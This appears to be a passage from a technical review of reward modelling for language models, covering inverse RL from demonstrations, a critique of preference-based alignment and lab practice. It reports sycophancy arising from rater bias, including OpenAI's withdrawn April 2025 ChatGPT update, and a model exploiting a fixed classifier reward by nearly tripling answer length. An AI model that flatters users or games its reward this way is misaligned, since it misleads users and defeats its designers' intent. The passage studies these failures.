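ε is the average error in the predicted chance of preferring agreement, and all the true and predicted chances lie between δ and 1 − δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average. The correction is then 0.56, so the theorem guarantees that the reward favours agreement only if raters prefer it at least about 64 percent of the time.

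They also construct a case in which the misfit reverses the sign. Two answers agree with the user and two correct them. One of the agreeing answers beats one of the correcting answers 98 percent of the time, which makes B positive, at 0.32. The other comparisons are inconsistent with this result, so the fitted model predicts a win rate of only 58 percent for that pair, and the learned reward favours correction by 0.07. Here the misfit hides a bias that most designers would want to remove, but a designer who wanted to know what raters prefer would draw the wrong conclusion. The average reward can also mislead when the model fits perfectly, because agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons and still have a lower average reward if a few of those answers lose overwhelmingly.

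Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a mistake, and scored them with public reward models of up to about 7 billion parameters. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. But the two groups of answers may also have differed in style, and without raters' choices on the same prompts, the experiments can't separate the effect of the raters' bias from that of the reward models' poor fit to their choices.

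The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. To use it, a designer must already suspect that agreement is the problem and have a reliable way to detect such answers.

### Inferring a reward from written answers

The first stage of training is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrated answers. Zeng and colleagues show how to infer a reward from the same demonstrations. They look for the reward for which the best policy, given the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, makes the demonstrated answers most probable. They treat the reward model of the standard procedure as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, because a comparison is a choice between two answers, while a demonstration is a choice among all possible answers. The method alternates between raising the reward of demonstrated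 answers relative to the model's own and training the model on the new reward.

If the reward can be any function, inferring it from demonstrations has no advantage in principle over plain imitation, because the best fit gives the same policy. Any benefit has to come from restricting the reward or from training the model on answers it writes itself.

The restriction also matters because a classifier that separates people's answers from a model's may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. To reduce that risk, Sun and van der Schaar had earlier compared a model's outputs from before and after it imitated the demonstrations.

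Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward much further. They describe each answer by eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's answers using these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that an answer is a demonstration. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, and each audience had a separate classifier.

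The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model in several ways and had another language model compare its answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, the judge chose the trained model's answers 79 percent of the time after imitation alone and 86 percent after further training on the inferred reward. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after imitation gave 74 percent, so the demonstrations contained useful information about how to weigh the features. But a prompted language model wrote the demonstrations, so the study doesn't test whether the method can infer what people want.

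The small number of features made one failure easy to diagnose. When the researchers trained the classifier once and then left it fixed, it gave extra reward to long answers. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored one of the model's answers only 8 percent of the time. That is a useful warning sign, because a reward that explains the demonstrations should not rank them below most imitations. Retraining the classifier as the model changed kept the average length near 650 tokens, and demonstrations then outscored the model's answers 54 percent of the time.

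A figure near 50 percent means that this classifier can no longer tell the two kinds of answer apart, but the features may still be incomplete. If the demonstrations had also been funny, and none of the features reflected humour, the figure could still have been 50 percent even if the model's answers weren't funny. Wiliński and colleagues say that their reward can't recover behaviour that the features don't expose. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm had the same limit.

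### Asking a language model for candidates

Language models can also suggest features that are missing from a list. Of the systems described earlier, the one by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues does this only before any comparisons take place, and the one by Merker and colleagues only shortens a list.

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, has a language model write whole reward functions as code. The system trains simulated robots on each one, then gives the language model the results and prompts it for better versions. It can reject every candidate in a round, but only because the researchers also supply a measure of success, which a system that has to infer what somebody wants doesn't have.

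In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing for a missing hypothesis. Their system alternates between inverse reinforcement learning, which sets the weights on the current features, and a language model, which proposes features that might explain the demonstrations better. They report that the system can recognise when features are missing and define new ones without human help. In the cup example, if a person repeatedly took path 3 and neither height nor laptop time could explain it, a language model might well propose the distance to the person's body.

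This combination looks promising because a test of fit can detect that a feature is missing but can't name it, and a poor fit can serve as the signal a language model needs to start proposing features. Like other methods based on fit, it can't detect a false objective that fits every trip, so in that case the robot wouldn't ask for another feature.

### Are preferences the right target?

All these methods assume that a good model of people's preferences would be a good objective. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, because people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and a choice between two answers doesn't record which values were involved. They also question, as *The Specification Trap* does, whether a utility function can represent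 all of a person's values, and they deny that rationality requires people to have one. They also object to combining everybody's preferences into a single target. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

If they are right, no reward model could represent the intended objective, so adding a missing feature, using a larger network or recruiting more raters would not bring the model any closer to it.

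The strongest reply is that training a model to meet a standard for good assistants still requires people to judge which of two answers meets it better. A reward model can be fitted to these comparisons in the usual way, and its score then measures how well an answer meets the standard instead of how much a rater likes it. The method survives, but much of the objection stands, because raters must be asked a different question and somebody has to write the standard first. The method also still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single score for each answer can account for the raters' choices. Raters who agree on a standard may still disagree about how to apply it, and their pooled choices can then be as hard to summarise in one number as their personal preferences.

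### How laboratories describe their reward signals

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that the models use it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. A language model then does part of the inference by judging what a written text implies.

For mathematics and programming, laboratories can often avoid reward inference. Zeng and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with programs that check whether an answer is correct. One reproduction of that work gives 2 points for an answer that matches the known solution, −1.5 for one that doesn't and −2 for one that the program can't read, then adds or subtracts a point for format. Like any written objective, such a reward can leave things out. A version of R1 trained only on such rules mixed languages in its answers, so DeepSeek added demonstrations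 and preference data in later stages.

OpenAI's most detailed public account of combining reward signals is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days. OpenAI says it trains models on reward signals from a variety of sources, and their relative weights shape the result. Among other changes, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the standard evaluations had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which the new reward signal also measured.
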